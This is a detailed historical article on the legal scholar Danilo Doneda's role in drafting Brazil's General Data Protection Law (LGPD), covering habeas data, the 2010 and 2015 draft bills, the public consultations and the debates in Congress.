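# Danilo Doneda and the drafting of Brazil's General Data Protection Law

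## Data protection in Brazil before 2010 and Doneda's early work

Danilo Doneda (1970–2022) was a Brazilian lawyer and law professor who specialised in the protection of personal data. He took his first law degree at the Federal University of Paraná and his master's and doctorate in civil law at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ). He later worked on a draft data protection bill for the Ministry of Justice, and much of Law 13.709 of 2018, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD), comes from that draft. Obituaries describe his role in the law differently. His colleagues at CEDIS, the research centre he directed, wrote in its *Weighing Note* that people consider him one of the "fathers" of the law. Bryant wrote in *Privacy community mourns death of Danilo Doneda, Brazilian data protection ‘trailblazer’*, for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, that he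 "helped to draft" it.

Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018*, 2018), covers almost any operation that a company, public body or individual carries out on personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable natural person. The operation must take place in Brazil, target people there or use data collected there. The law excludes purely private use, journalism, art, national defence and criminal investigation. Anyone who processes data must follow ten principles, including a specific purpose, use of the minimum necessary, security and non-discrimination, and must have one of ten legal bases, such as consent, a contract, a legal duty or a legitimate interest. People can demand access to their data, correction, deletion and transfer to another provider, and can ask for a review of fully automated decisions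 about them. A national authority, the ANPD, supervises compliance and can impose fines. The law has applied since September 2020 and its penalties since August 2021.

### Being left alone and keeping control

Data protection grew out of privacy law, and the two still overlap. The classic formula for privacy, the "right to be let alone", comes from an 1890 article by the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. It suits cases of intrusion, such as a neighbour looking through a window or a newspaper printing a family secret. Data protection deals with information that other people already hold, often legitimately, and how they use it.

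A credit file shows how data protection differs from a right to be left alone. Suppose a shop refuses to sell a woman a refrigerator on instalments because a credit bureau lists her as a debtor, although she paid the debt two years ago. A right to be left alone does little for her, because nobody has entered her home or opened her letters, the debt was real, and she gave the original lender her details herself. She needs to know that the file exists, to read it, to find out who supplied the entry and to have it corrected. She may also reasonably want to stop the bureau from selling the file to an employer, even if everything in it were true.

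### What Brazilian law offered

Brazil's 1988 Constitution created *habeas data*, a court action that lets people see and correct the information held about them in databases "of governmental entities or of public character". The name echoes habeas corpus, the remedy against unlawful detention. Brazil had just left a military dictatorship whose security services had kept files on opponents. In *O habeas data no ordenamento brasileiro e a proteção de dados pessoais*, Doneda (2007) interpreted the action as a response to that abuse more than to computers or foreign data protection law.

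The framers had a broader proposal from a preparatory commission. It included a right of access to publicly and privately held records, limits on processing data about political or religious beliefs, and a federal law on who could keep computer records and for what purposes. Doneda pointed out that the Constitution kept the court action but dropped the substantive rights it was meant to serve. The rapporteur of the constituent assembly also removed a clause that would have let associations sue, according to a 1987 press report cited in *A proteção coletiva dos dados pessoais no Brasil* (Zanatta, 2022).

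The courts then narrowed habeas data further. Osmar Alves de Melo, a lawyer who had opposed the dictatorship, went to court for his records at the National Intelligence Service on the first day after the Constitution took effect. The service's lawyers argued that he had no case because he had not first asked the service for them and been refused. Most of the judges agreed, though Justice Ilmar Galvão objected that this deprived the guarantee of its effect. In May 1990 the Superior Court of Justice made a prior refusal a general requirement, and a 1997 statute confirmed it, requiring applicants to attach proof of a refusal or of more than ten days without a decision. Zanatta calls the result a bureaucratisation of habeas data, which seems fair, given that it turned away some of the people the action was created for.

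Doneda's criticism of habeas data went beyond procedure. In 2007 he wrote that most processing happens without the person noticing, so a system that relies mainly on lawsuits helps only people who already suspect something. They must first make an administrative request, which the holder of the data can ignore without a direct penalty, and then hire a lawyer, which habeas corpus does not require. If they succeed, they can see and correct a record, but the action does not settle whether anyone should have collected the data or may pass it on. Doneda thought legislators could either split habeas data into several actions, one for each task of a modern data protection system, or keep it as a tool for access and correction within a larger system built on other foundations. The LGPD is closer to the second option. People now send a free request directly to whoever controls the data, and the old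 habeas data statute is still one of the laws that set deadlines and procedure for claims against public bodies.

For people with credit files, the more useful rule was article 43 of the Consumer Protection Code of 1990. Antonio Herman Benjamin, one of the jurists behind the Code, traced it to American sources, chiefly the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and a model consumer statute of the same year. Article 43 lets consumers see the files kept on them and the sources of the entries, and have errors corrected. Whoever opens a file must tell the consumer. Entries must be objective, clear and true, and negative information expires after five years. The article also classes consumer databases and credit bureaus as entities "of public character", which made them subject to habeas data. President Fernando Collor had vetoed a separate clause applying habeas data to consumers, but the veto had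 little effect because this provision remained in the Code.

Article 43 worked within its field, but it protected people only as consumers. It did not cover a public hospital's records on a patient or an employer's records on a worker. It also contained no general requirement of consent, as Doneda noted in a passage that Zanatta discusses. Doneda found several data protection principles in the Code, but no general system.

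Other legal protections were scattered. The Constitution protected intimacy and private life in one clause and the secrecy of correspondence, telephone calls and data communications in another. Tax officials had a duty of secrecy, the Penal Code punished violations of the home, correspondence and secrets, and some professions had their own confidentiality rules. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor who often worked with Doneda, described the sectoral statutes before 2018 as a "patchwork quilt" (Mendes, in *Proteção de dados pessoais*) that left individuals weakly protected and companies unsure of their duties.

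Doneda thought the gaps had a common cause. Brazilian lawyers tended to classify information as public or private, or as secret or open, and to attach a fixed rule to each label. In his view, the risk also depends on why someone collected the information, what they combine it with, and who sees it next, which the labels leave out. He pointed to a Supreme Federal Court decision published in February 2007, which held that the Constitution protects the *communication* of data but not data stored on a computer. On that reading, a message loses its protection once it arrives, and a database assembled from harmless pieces of information raises no constitutional question.

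Others had wanted a general data protection statute long before Doneda. Zanatta traces the first Brazilian bill to 1977, when critics of the military government feared its planned national register of persons. That bill relied on licensing and control of purpose, and it ran into constitutional objections. Further federal proposals failed in the 1980s, though the states of Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo passed access laws. Doneda later supplied a theory of what a general statute should protect.

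### The 2006 book

Doneda set out that theory in *Da privacidade à proteção de dados pessoais* ("From privacy to the protection of personal data"), published in 2006 and based on the doctoral thesis he completed at UERJ in 2004 under the civil lawyer Gustavo Tepedino. *Resenha do livro “Da privacidade à proteção de dados pessoais”* (Valim, 2022) is the fullest short account of the book. It follows the second edition of 2019, which Doneda had adapted to the LGPD, so some of its details may not apply to the 2006 text. Its account of the core argument does apply, because Doneda restated that argument in articles in 2007 and 2011, before the LGPD existed.

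The book begins with history. Societies had always protected parts of what we now call privacy, but under separate headings. A distinct private sphere took shape from the sixteenth century, with the end of feudalism and the rise of the nation-state, and industrial cities later gave more people physical privacy. Doneda valued Warren and Brandeis for separating privacy from property and basing it on "inviolate personality". He also warned Brazilian readers against borrowing too freely from American cases, since US courts have extended the right to privacy so far that a lawyer trained in civil law might take it for a general right of personality.

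Doneda specialised in that last category. His early article *Os direitos da personalidade no Código Civil* had examined the chapter on personality rights in the 2002 Civil Code, which was the first time Brazilian legislators had dealt with these rights as a group. Personality rights protect what belongs to someone simply as a person, such as name, image and honour. If a data file represents a person when a bank or ministry makes a decision, then rules about the file are also rules about the person. The book's argument depends mostly on this step.

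Doneda distinguished the information people hand over for a given purpose from the information others derive from it by profiling and data mining. For example, a shopper knows that the supermarket has a record of her purchases but not what it has inferred from them, and it may use those inferences for purposes she never foresaw. He argued that when an organisation knows someone only through a profile, predictions based on that profile can reduce the choices the person gets.

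Doneda then traced how the law responded. Public opposition stopped government plans for unified databases in the United States (the National Data Center) and France (SAFARI). Doneda called these Pyrrhic victories, because the debate had focused on the size of the database and overlooked the question of how anyone, with any database, may treat personal data. The German Constitutional Court came closer to addressing that question in its census judgment of 15 December 1983, which recognised a right to "informational self-determination", meaning a person's power to control the collection, use and transmission of data about them.

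For the statutes he borrowed a scheme of four generations from the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, which Doneda (2011), in *A proteção dos dados pessoais como um direito fundamental*, sets out again:

| Generation | Examples or period | Main idea | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hesse 1970, Sweden 1973 | The state licenses large databases | Databases multiplied beyond any licensing system |
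| Second | France 1978 | Citizens can refuse the use of their data | Refusal shut people out of parts of ordinary life |
| Third | 1980s | Citizens take part at each stage of processing | Only a minority could bear the cost of using the rights |
| Fourth | Later laws | Collective safeguards, including independent authorities | |

The table shows why Doneda never relied on individual choice alone. He criticised what he called the "myth of consent", the belief that a signature makes any processing legitimate. Valim quotes him as saying that in practice the choice is often "take it or leave it". He wanted to keep consent but stop lawyers from treating it as a contract. In his view, consent authorises a use for a stated purpose, and the person can withdraw it at any time, though an abusive withdrawal may give rise to damages. The LGPD also lets people revoke consent at any time.

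Doneda thought privacy too narrow a basis for all of data protection. The special rules for sensitive data, such as health or religion, exist largely to prevent discrimination, so they are based on equality. He preferred to base data protection on the general protection of the human person that he and Tepedino found in the Constitution's clauses on dignity and citizenship. Yet he accepted in 2007 that deriving data protection from the existing constitutional protection of privacy, rather than treating it as a right of its own, would bring personal data under the Constitution. He urged judges to read the clauses on private life and on communications together for that purpose. There is some tension between asking courts to apply this remedy at once and arguing that privacy was too narrow, which supported the case for new legislation. In 2011 he described data protection as "a kind of heir"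 to privacy, still linked to it but with rules that privacy never had.

Much of this came from Italy. Doneda followed the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà in using a working definition of privacy as the right to keep control over one's own information and to decide how to build one's private sphere. He also liked to quote Rodotà's 1973 remark that the real novelty of computers was to turn scattered information into organised information. According to CEDIS, Doneda worked directly with Rodotà at the Italian data protection authority before he began teaching in Brazil. Bryant lists him as a visiting researcher there, at the University of Camerino and at the Max Planck Institute in Hamburg. In 2008 he and Luciana Cabral Doneda published a Portuguese translation of Rodotà's essays on the surveillance society. Piccelli (2016) uses this edition in *A Dimensão Política do Uso de Dados Privados*. Doneda's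 time at the authority may help explain why his plans continued to include a supervisory body, which Brazil then lacked.

In the autumn of 2010, Doneda presented slides titled *A proteção de dados na Sociedade da Informação* at a privacy seminar in São Paulo (Doneda, 2010). He summed up the field's history as a move "from secrecy to control", compared the European and American models, and sketched a Brazilian statute with a supervisory authority and seven principles: purpose, necessity, proportionality, quality, transparency, security and free access. The LGPD lists six of these as principles and includes proportionality in its definition of necessity. Most of the seven had circulated since the Council of Europe's data protection convention and the OECD guidelines of around 1980, both of which he cited, so the overlap is weaker evidence of his influence than it looks.

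### How a bill becomes law in Brazil

A government bill usually starts as an *anteprojeto*, a nonbinding draft written by a ministry. The president sends the bill to Congress, where the Chamber of Deputies votes first and the Senate second; if the Senate amends the text, the Chamber decides on the amendments. The president may then sign the bill or veto all or part of it, and Congress may override the veto. Deputies and senators can also introduce bills themselves. Doneda's official work began at the *anteprojeto* stage, after talks in the Mercosur trade bloc had helped put data protection on the Ministry of Justice's agenda.

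Presidents can also act faster by issuing a provisional measure, which takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress converts it into law within a set period. The president and Congress used all of these powers on the LGPD, according to the notes in the Câmara dos Deputados text. The president vetoed the articles on the national authority in August 2018, then created one by provisional measure that December. Congress amended the measure and converted it into Law 13.853 in July 2019. The president vetoed some of the amendments, and in December 2019 Congress restored several provisions of the article on penalties, including the power to suspend or ban an offender's data processing.

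## The first draft bill and its public consultation, 2008–2011

Brazil's draft bill grew out of trade talks. Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, had a working group on electronic commerce called Subgroup 13, and in 2004 Argentina proposed that the group adopt common rules on personal data. Argentina already had a general data protection law, and the European Commission had recognised its protection as adequate, which made it easier to receive data from Europe. Brazil had neither, and once it agreed to discuss the proposal, it needed its own position. A timeline that Doneda showed in April 2018 begins with Brazil's 2005 response to Argentina, followed by five years of talks among the ministries of Justice, Development, and Science and Technology.

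The Ministry of Development, Industry and Foreign Trade took the lead at first. In November 2005 it held a three-day international seminar in São Paulo with the Ministry of Justice, supported by the credit bureau Serasa and the state-controlled Banco do Brasil, among others. Zanatta, citing the proceedings, reports that the trade ministry's electronic commerce manager, Rogério Vianna, said in his opening speech that data protection mattered to the ministry because it affected Brazil's ability to attract investment in information technology. Rodotà, whose work shaped Doneda's 2006 book, urged Brazil to follow Argentina in adopting general rules like Europe's. The two ministries also asked specialists whether they preferred one general law or separate rules for each sector.

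Leonardo Bessa, a prosecutor in the Federal District who studied consumer databases, had attended Doneda's doctoral defence and recommended him as a legal consultant. Doneda told Zanatta in 2021 that he then advised both ministries, sometimes formally and sometimes not.

Over the next few years the work moved to the Ministry of Justice's Department of Consumer Protection and Defence (DPDC). The department watched Mercosur partly because consumer lawyers feared that harmonisation would treat Brazil's strong consumer rules as trade barriers and weaken them. It also compared consumer law in Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Peru, and found that Argentina regulated databases through a separate data protection law with its own supervisory body, while Brazil relied on its Consumer Protection Code. Subgroup 13 finally agreed on a text on 28 May 2010 and passed it to Mercosur's executive body, which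 never adopted it. By May 2010, the department was working towards a national bill.

### Cartagena and the 2010 study

In 2008 the department sent Laura Schertel Mendes to Cartagena, Colombia, for the annual meeting of the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, a forum of authorities and specialists from Latin America, Spain and Portugal. Doneda was already well known there. He edited a blog called *Habeas Data Brasil* and had set up an online forum with colleagues from Argentina, Colombia and Chile. He and Mendes met at Cartagena, and the first sketch of a Brazilian bill dates from that meeting. It drew on a technical consultancy for the Ministry of Science and Technology about the proposed Mercosur agreement. The detail about the sketch relies on Doneda's memory, since he gave it to Zanatta in 2022, fourteen years later. Zanatta doubts that the network directly influenced the draft's wording,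 and thinks it mattered more for the contacts and regional legitimacy it provided.

Mendes, Doneda's contact in the ministry, had joined the department in June 2006. In 2008 she defended a master's dissertation at the University of Brasília on consumers' personal data. She argued that data protection should be a fundamental right separate from privacy, and that Brazil needed a statute with sanctions and an administrative body to apply it. Her own research had therefore led her to much of what the draft proposed. She later became the department's coordinator of supervision and control, and argued for data protection at public events. Zanatta attributes the draft to leading figures in the data protection debate with a strong attachment to consumer law, but does not say who wrote which articles. Mendes and Doneda can reasonably be called co-drafters, but it is much harder to say which of them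 wrote a given clause.

In 2010 Mendes and the department's director, Ricardo Morishita, commissioned a study from Doneda for the National School of Consumer Defence. The subtitle of the study, *A proteção de dados pessoais nas relações de consumo* (2010), translates as "beyond credit information". Until then, Brazilian debate about consumer data had largely been about who could list a debtor and for how long. Doneda recommended a general law flexible enough to cover the many other ways profiling and new technology could harm people. He also argued that Brazil had to go further than habeas data and article 43 of the Consumer Protection Code. According to Zanatta, this was the department's first official study of data protection, and it prepared the way for the draft bill that followed in November.

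### The Phorm case

While Doneda was arguing for a general law, a dispute over internet advertising gave the department a concrete example. Phorm, an American company, sold a system that internet providers could install in their own networks. The system used deep packet inspection, which looks inside data packets beyond the destination needed for ordinary routing, to read the addresses of the pages a customer visited. It inferred interests from these addresses, such as dating, politics or sport, and attached labels that advertisers could use. Protests in the United Kingdom from 2008 onwards had led British Telecom to drop its plans to work with the company.

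In March 2010 the British technology site *The Register* reported that Phorm was negotiating with the telecoms company Oi and several large Brazilian internet and media groups. The columnist Elio Gaspari then attacked the version of Phorm's service that Oi was offering its broadband customers as "Navegador". Gaspari wrote that people choose to use Google and pay nothing for it, whereas Oi's 4.5 million broadband customers were already paying for their connection. Navegador was presented to them on screen as a convenience that was already active, without saying clearly at the start that it tracked their browsing. Customers had not asked for it and had to switch it off if they did not want it.

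On 23 June 2010 the consumer department opened an administrative proceeding against Oi's company TNL PCS for suspected violations of consumers' rights, including privacy. In October Mendes told a Senate committee that the service lacked transparency, good faith and informed consent. The competition authority, however, approved a contract between Phorm and another operator, Telefônica, because it considered only the effect on competition. The department could thus show that it was willing to act on privacy but that existing law gave it few means of doing so. Zanatta cautiously suggests that the case helped create the political opportunity for the department to lead the drafting. That seems right about the department's leadership, but the idea of a bill was older, since the Cartagena sketch came two years before the proceeding.

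Doneda also thought the case was important for the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), whose members come from government, business, academia and civil society. In an interview with Pigatto, Aguiar and Bioni in *Plantando Sementes* (2023), he said that the case had helped establish a culture of data protection at the committee and that the committee had worked with the Ministry of Justice on a resolution.

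### Doneda's position in 2010

Doneda joined the department only in 2012, after Mendes had left for a doctorate in Germany. Before that, as a consultant under contract to UNESCO, he took technical responsibility for a seminar the department held in August 2010. The event included speakers from Argentina, Portugal and Uruguay and stressed how far Brazil had fallen behind its neighbours. He also coordinated the Brazilian Observatory of Digital Policies, a joint project of CGI.br and the Center for Technology and Society at the Getulio Vargas Foundation's law school in Rio de Janeiro (CTS/FGV). His slides from the autumn of 2010 list the centre as his affiliation.

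This arrangement fits how people described the draft at the time. Serpro's *Governo e Sociedade discutem Anteprojeto de Lei sobre Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2011), a notice on the federal data-processing company's site, names the FGV centre and the Ministry of Justice as jointly responsible for the draft. Doneda worked for the centre and Mendes for the ministry.

### The text of 30 November 2010

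The ministry published the 48-article draft on 30 November 2010, at an event where Mendes and Doneda appeared with the secretaries of economic law and legislative affairs and the department's new director, Juliana Pereira. *Comentários ao Anteprojeto de Lei sobre Proteção de Dados Pessoais* reproduces all the articles with criticisms that Monteiro and Lima wrote in 2011, when both were lawyers at a technology law firm.

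The draft covered public bodies, companies and individuals that processed personal data in Brazil, even if the database was abroad. It exempted domestic use and journalism, and left databases kept exclusively for public security and defence to a separate law. It defined personal data broadly, as any information about a person who could be identified, directly or indirectly, including the address or number of a device connected to a network. Monteiro and Lima noted that an internet address identifies a machine and not its user, but they supported including it because other data can link the two. The draft defined sensitive data as data that could cause discrimination, such as ethnic origin, political opinion, health and genetic data.

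Article 8 set out ten principles. Seven of them, including purpose and necessity, had appeared in Doneda's slides a few weeks earlier as his full list. The draft added good faith, responsibility for damage and prevention. The slides match the draft more closely than they match the final law, which is consistent with Doneda having helped write the article. But he was already part of the drafting group, so he may equally have been presenting principles that the group had agreed on together.

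Consent was the main rule. Under article 9, processing could happen only after the person had given "free, express and informed consent". In continuing services, such as a telephone contract, the company had to renew it periodically. Anyone could withdraw consent at any time, and it was void if the company had given misleading or unclear information. A company also generally needed consent to pass the data to someone else.

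Article 13 listed seven situations in which processing needed no consent:

- performing a contract or complying with a legal duty
- using unrestricted public records
- carrying out the functions of the state
- historical, scientific or statistical research
- protecting the life or physical safety of someone when the person concerned could not consent
- defending or enforcing a right in court
- recording unpaid debts, after written notice to the debtor

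The list had no equivalent of the legitimate interest ground in the LGPD. Suppose a shop wanted to study its customers' past purchases to decide where to open a new branch. The sales contracts would not require this, so the shop would need every customer's consent unless it could classify the study as statistical research. Doneda's link to a text that relied so much on consent is a little surprising, given his criticism of the "myth of consent". The draft addressed part of that criticism, because its ten principles still applied after someone had consented, and consent could not justify excessive collection.

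Monteiro and Lima thought the consent rules were too loose and incomplete. The draft did not prohibit pre-ticked boxes, although they observed that few users change such settings. They also warned that the exemption for statistics might cover behavioural advertising, since companies build audience profiles from data they have separated from people's names.

People could ask whether an organisation held data about them and get a full copy free of charge within five days, with an explanation of where the data came from and the logic and criteria used to process it. Monteiro and Lima worried that having to explain the logic and criteria could force a company like Google to reveal its search algorithm to competitors. Organisations also had five days to correct wrong data or to delete, block or anonymise data that was excessive or unlawfully processed. People could object to advertising uses even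 after the company had anonymised the data. Another article limited decisions based only on automated profiling.

The draft's origins in consumer law were clearest in its enforcement rules. Article 6 called data processing a "risk activity" and required anyone who caused damage through it to pay compensation. Monteiro and Lima read this as strict liability, meaning that a victim would have to prove the damage and its cause, but not that the company had been careless. Article 7 allowed collective lawsuits under the Consumer Protection Code and the 1985 law on public civil actions. A consumer association or prosecutor could therefore sue on behalf of everyone whose browsing a provider had tracked, most of whom would never sue themselves. This addressed one of Doneda's complaints about habeas data, that it helped only people who already suspected something.

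The draft also created a National Council for the Protection of Personal Data, with administrative, budgetary and financial autonomy, as the "guarantee authority", a term that echoes the name of the Italian body where Doneda had worked. The council could issue rules, hear complaints, block processing and order privacy impact studies. It could also fine a company up to 20 per cent of its previous year's gross revenue, net of taxes, or close a database. But the draft left the council's structure to another law. Doneda told Pigatto and colleagues that the drafters knew independence would be hard to achieve but refused to compromise on it, because without it Brazil would have a "second-class" system.

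Zanatta rejects the view of some later commentators that the LGPD was closely modelled on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and points to Mercosur and Brazilian consumer law. The dates partly support this argument, since the EU adopted its regulation in 2016, more than five years after this draft. But European influence was strong from the start. Monteiro and Lima name the EU's 1995 data protection directive and Canada's law among the draft's models. Like the directive, the draft restricted data transfers to countries without comparable protection.

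### The online consultation

The ministry had recently consulted the public online about the Marco Civil da Internet, a bill on the rights and duties of internet users and companies, and it used a similar method for the data protection draft. Doneda's observatory organised a blog on Cultura Digital, a public online platform. The blog carried the draft and a debate section where anyone could post comments and suggestions until 30 April 2011. Trade negotiators had discussed the earlier Mercosur text largely in private, so this was most Brazilians' first chance to read a government proposal on data protection.

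The organisers also took the draft to people who might not find the blog. CGI.br and its executive arm, NIC.br, held a workshop with two FGV centres. According to Serpro, it brought together prosecutors, the consumer association Idec, the banking federation Febraban and the credit bureau Serasa. They discussed online monitoring, the linking of databases and the powers of the proposed authority, all of which mattered to banks and credit bureaus.

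The consultation drew about 700 contributions, according to *A proteção de dados e os programas de autorregulamentação*, a May 2011 bulletin from the law firm Levy & Salomão Advogados. One organisation could comment on many articles, so this is not the number of participants. Zanatta concludes that participation was low and that a few associations and institutions already involved in the subject dominated the debate. The field was small, and CGI.br's first privacy seminar, held in the same year as the launch, had an audience of 94. Doneda recalled that for a long time talking about the draft meant explaining the basics, and that the discussion never got deeper than three on a scale of zero to ten. He also thought that some companies had understood the subject before civil society did, because they exchanged data with head offices abroad.

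The consultation therefore made the process more open by giving outsiders a published text to criticise, which they had lacked during the trade talks. But it did not make the process representative, and it is weak evidence of what the wider public wanted.

### Command and control

Businesses were uneasy about how much the draft left to the state. Levy & Salomão Advogados welcomed the legal certainty of a general law, but warned that it should not impose unreasonable costs on databases or slow the lawful flow of information. The legal scholar Clara Keller later summed up the criticism as one of "command and control", in which the state writes the rules, inspects and punishes, with little room for industry to share the work. The consent rule and the 20 per cent fine help explain this criticism.

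Eduardo Parajo, a business representative whom Pigatto and colleagues interviewed a decade later, favored self-regulation because companies quickly find ways around laws written for a particular technology. His best example was spam, which Brazilian providers and CGI.br reduced through negotiation, without fining anyone. He added that a fine too small to trouble a large company could destroy a small one. The spam example is limited, however, because providers gain from reducing spam, which burdens their networks and annoys their customers, whereas Oi stood to earn money from tracking its customers.

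The drafters came closest to a reply in article 45 of the draft. It let companies, alone or through their associations, write codes of good practice that would bind those who adopted them and the members of the profession concerned. The authority could ask for codes, help write them and refuse any that conflicted with the law, and it was to give priority to surveillance, advertising, credit bureaus and insurance. Levy & Salomão Advogados saw the article as consistent with the department's recent policy of encouraging companies to regulate themselves, and advised clients to start early.

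Article 45 weakens Keller's criticism but does not refute it. A code could add detail to the law, but it could not replace consent with another safeguard, and the draft contained no reduction in penalties for companies that followed a code. The choice looks deliberate, because Doneda's autumn slides had listed self-regulation as a feature of the American model, and the supervisory authority and consent as features of the European one.

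After April 2011 the department had to review the contributions, finish the text and send it to the Casa Civil, the president's chief-of-staff office, before it could reach Congress. The discussion then became confidential. Doneda told Pigatto and colleagues that most people in the administration disliked the idea and at first saw it as madness from the consumer protection side.

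## From the second draft to the enacted law, 2012–2018

The ministry took almost four years to revise the 2010 draft, and Doneda spent much of that time working there. He joined in 2012 and became general coordinator of market studies and monitoring in the National Consumer Secretariat (Senacon), which had taken over the consumer department. He later advised Senacon as a consultant for the United Nations Development Programme. Fachin (2018) lists both posts in an interview with him for the magazine *IHU On-Line*.

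Congress had meanwhile passed laws on parts of the subject: credit histories and access to public information in 2011, computer crime in 2012, and internet users' rights (the Marco Civil) in 2014. In October 2014 the secretariat announced that it would have to revise its draft to take account of these laws, according to Luciano's undergraduate thesis at the University of Brasília, *O Poder Executivo está online* (2016).

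Senators had also started writing their own general bills. Antonio Carlos Valadares introduced Bill 330/2013 after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. He also cited a decision by Brazil's electoral court to give the credit bureau Serasa the data of 141 million voters. The court withdrew that decision after criticism. Vital do Rêgo followed with Bill 181/2014.

### The Senate hearing of December 2014

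On 2 December 2014 the Senate's constitution and justice committee held a hearing on Bill 181. Doneda represented the justice minister, José Eduardo Cardozo, and was the last of ten speakers. The transcript is in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 50ª Reunião Extraordinária da Comissão de Constituição, Justiça e Cidadania* (2014).

The banks were the most hostile to the bill. Leandro Vilain of the banking federation Febraban asked the senators to rewrite it substantially or reject it. He said that if banks had to explain the logic of their credit decisions, fraudsters would learn what to lie about and competitors would copy each other's models. The bill also let a refused applicant demand a decision by a human. Vilain thought this pointless, because an employee would apply the same rules and get the same result, only more slowly and with more errors. His argument assumes the data are correct. If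 a credit bureau still lists a debt that the applicant has paid, an employee can look at the receipt, while rerunning the calculation would repeat the mistake.

Other speakers concentrated on consent. Carol Conway of the internet association Abranet wanted transparency to be the "golden rule", with consent required only where it made sense. Mônica Rosina, a law lecturer at the Getulio Vargas Foundation in São Paulo, cited an estimate that people would need a third of the year to read the terms of everything they use online. Manoel dos Santos, speaking for the software companies, asked whether Brazil needed a separate law, since adding two or three articles to the Marco Civil might be enough.

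Doneda told the senators that the main problem was "informational asymmetry", and that privacy was only part of it. Several speakers had assured the committee that their industries did not abuse personal data. He replied that this only meant they had power and chose not to use it. In his view, those who hold such power should be more transparent, and people who cannot see what happens to their data need stronger guarantees.

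He also made an economic case. By his count, 102 countries had general data protection laws, and 92 of them had a public authority to apply them. Foreign companies found it hard to send personal data to Brazil, so Argentina, Chile and Colombia were winning outsourcing work that Brazilian firms could have done. He agreed with Santos that having many separate laws was dangerous, but drew the opposite conclusion, that Brazil needed a general law. Telephone regulations, the Consumer Protection Code and the Marco Civil already dealt with personal data, and their rules would conflict without one. He reminded Febraban that many countries had rules at least as strict as those it objected to. He did not directly answer the complaint that nobody can read so many requests for consent.

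Renato Opice Blum, a technology lawyer, told the committee that Doneda had inspired and even written the ministry's draft, drawing on his doctorate in Europe. Doneda's doctorate was Brazilian. The remark is good evidence of Doneda's reputation in 2014 but weaker evidence of who wrote the draft.

### The 2015 consultation

The ministry published its second draft on 28 January 2015 on its consultation site, Pensando o Direito, and took comments until 5 July. People could comment on individual articles, write about a general topic or send a document. The pages received almost 50,000 visits.

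Sources differ on the size of the response. Juliana Pereira, the head of Senacon, announced 1,127 contributions of all kinds. Monteiro and Bioni report more than 1,500 comments in *Principais inovações da nova versão do Anteprojeto de Lei*, a short commentary on the revised text. Luciano found and analysed 933 usable comments on the draft's articles, from 207 participants.

By her count, nineteen participants wrote 56 per cent of the comments. Nine organisations, among them Abranet, the software alliance BSA and the insurers' confederation, wrote almost a third. Many other organisations sent documents, which she did not count, so the real share from organisations was probably larger. Only 9 per cent of the comments engaged with another participant's comment.

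Luciano also interviewed two unnamed officials. One had held the same coordinating post as Doneda and then become a consultant, so he was very likely Doneda. The official thought an online consultation reached a wider range of people than traditional methods, but worried that companies and associations still dominated. He said that publishing a legal text naturally excludes people who do not know the field but will have to live under the law. He wanted simpler language so that consultations would not remain limited to a small elite.

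### What changed by October 2015

The ministry released its revised text, the *Anteprojeto de Lei*, on 20 October 2015. Doneda, by then a consultant, presented the changes at a seminar that month. Researchers at the Federal University of Minas Gerais and at a web technology centre run by NIC.br had helped the secretariat analyse the comments.

The largest change was to consent. Like the 2010 text, the January draft had made consent the rule and everything else an exception. The October version listed consent alongside eight other legal bases. It also lowered the standard for consent, which now had to be "free and unequivocal", and express only for sensitive data such as health or religion. For example, a customer who types her address into a box marked "send me offers" leaves little doubt that she wants them, even if she hasn't signed anything.

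Several safeguards remained. The company had to prove that it had obtained consent, general authorisations were void, and people could withdraw consent at any time. If a service was available only to those who consented, the company had to say so prominently and explain how users could still control their data. Monteiro and Bioni thought this opened the way to "granular" consent, in which people accept some uses of their data and refuse others. This partly addressed the "take it or leave it" choice that Doneda had criticised in his book.

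The other major change was legitimate interest. A shop that wanted to study past purchases before choosing the site of a new branch no longer needed every customer's consent. Article 10 of the October text let it go ahead if it met these conditions:

- the study was necessary and answered a concrete situation
- customers could reasonably expect it
- the shop was open about it and gave them an effective way to object
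- it used only the data it strictly needed, anonymised where the purpose allowed

The supervisory body could also ask the shop for a privacy impact report. Doneda explained at the seminar that the conditions were meant to stop legitimate interest from becoming an escape valve. Monteiro and Bioni considered some of these conditions, including the one on people's expectations, stricter than the European regulation then under negotiation.

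The comments largely explain both changes. Pereira listed consent and legitimate interest among the most debated topics, along with anonymous data, the public sector and the supervisory body. According to her, commenters on consent converged on the word "unequivocal", and those who addressed legitimate interest asked the ministry to add it, with objective criteria. The ministry made both changes. But the consultation was probably not the only cause, since business groups had attacked express consent at the Senate hearing, and European law had recognised legitimate interest since 1995.

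Some changes were unfavorable to business. The earlier drafts had let anyone process unrestricted public data without consent. The October text required anyone using such data to respect the reason it was published. Under this rule, if a ministry published its employees' salaries so that citizens could check its spending, a lender could not simply use the list to find customers. The new text also classed biometric data as sensitive and gave people a right to move their data to another provider. It added a chapter on public bodies, which Monteiro and Bioni welcomed as a timid advance.

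### Bill 5276/2016 in Congress

President Dilma Rousseff's government sent the text to Congress on 11 May 2016, the day before the Senate suspended her for her impeachment trial. It became Bill 5276/2016. The government had asked for urgent treatment, which gives each house 45 days to vote before the bill starts to block other business, but the Chamber of Deputies took two years.

That autumn, Mendes and Doneda (2016) defended the bill in a law journal article, *Marco jurídico para a cidadania digital*. They called it a mature text, after two consultations with more than 2,000 contributions, and compatible with international standards. They stressed that it was a single general law, because the same person is a taxpayer, patient, worker and consumer, and organisations build profiles of her in each of these roles. They were defending a project they had both worked on since 2008. The number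 of contributions is also a poor guide to how many people took part.

Credit bureaus accepted the need for a law but wanted a narrower one. Their position paper, *Projeto de Lei nº 5.276/2016*, proposed article-by-article amendments to exclude publicly available data, remove biometric data from the sensitive category and let companies use names, addresses and identity numbers without consent. The bureaus argued that such details only identify people and reveal nothing intimate. This argument relied on the old division between secret and open information that Doneda had rejected in 2007, since a name and identity number are what a company needs to join one file to another.

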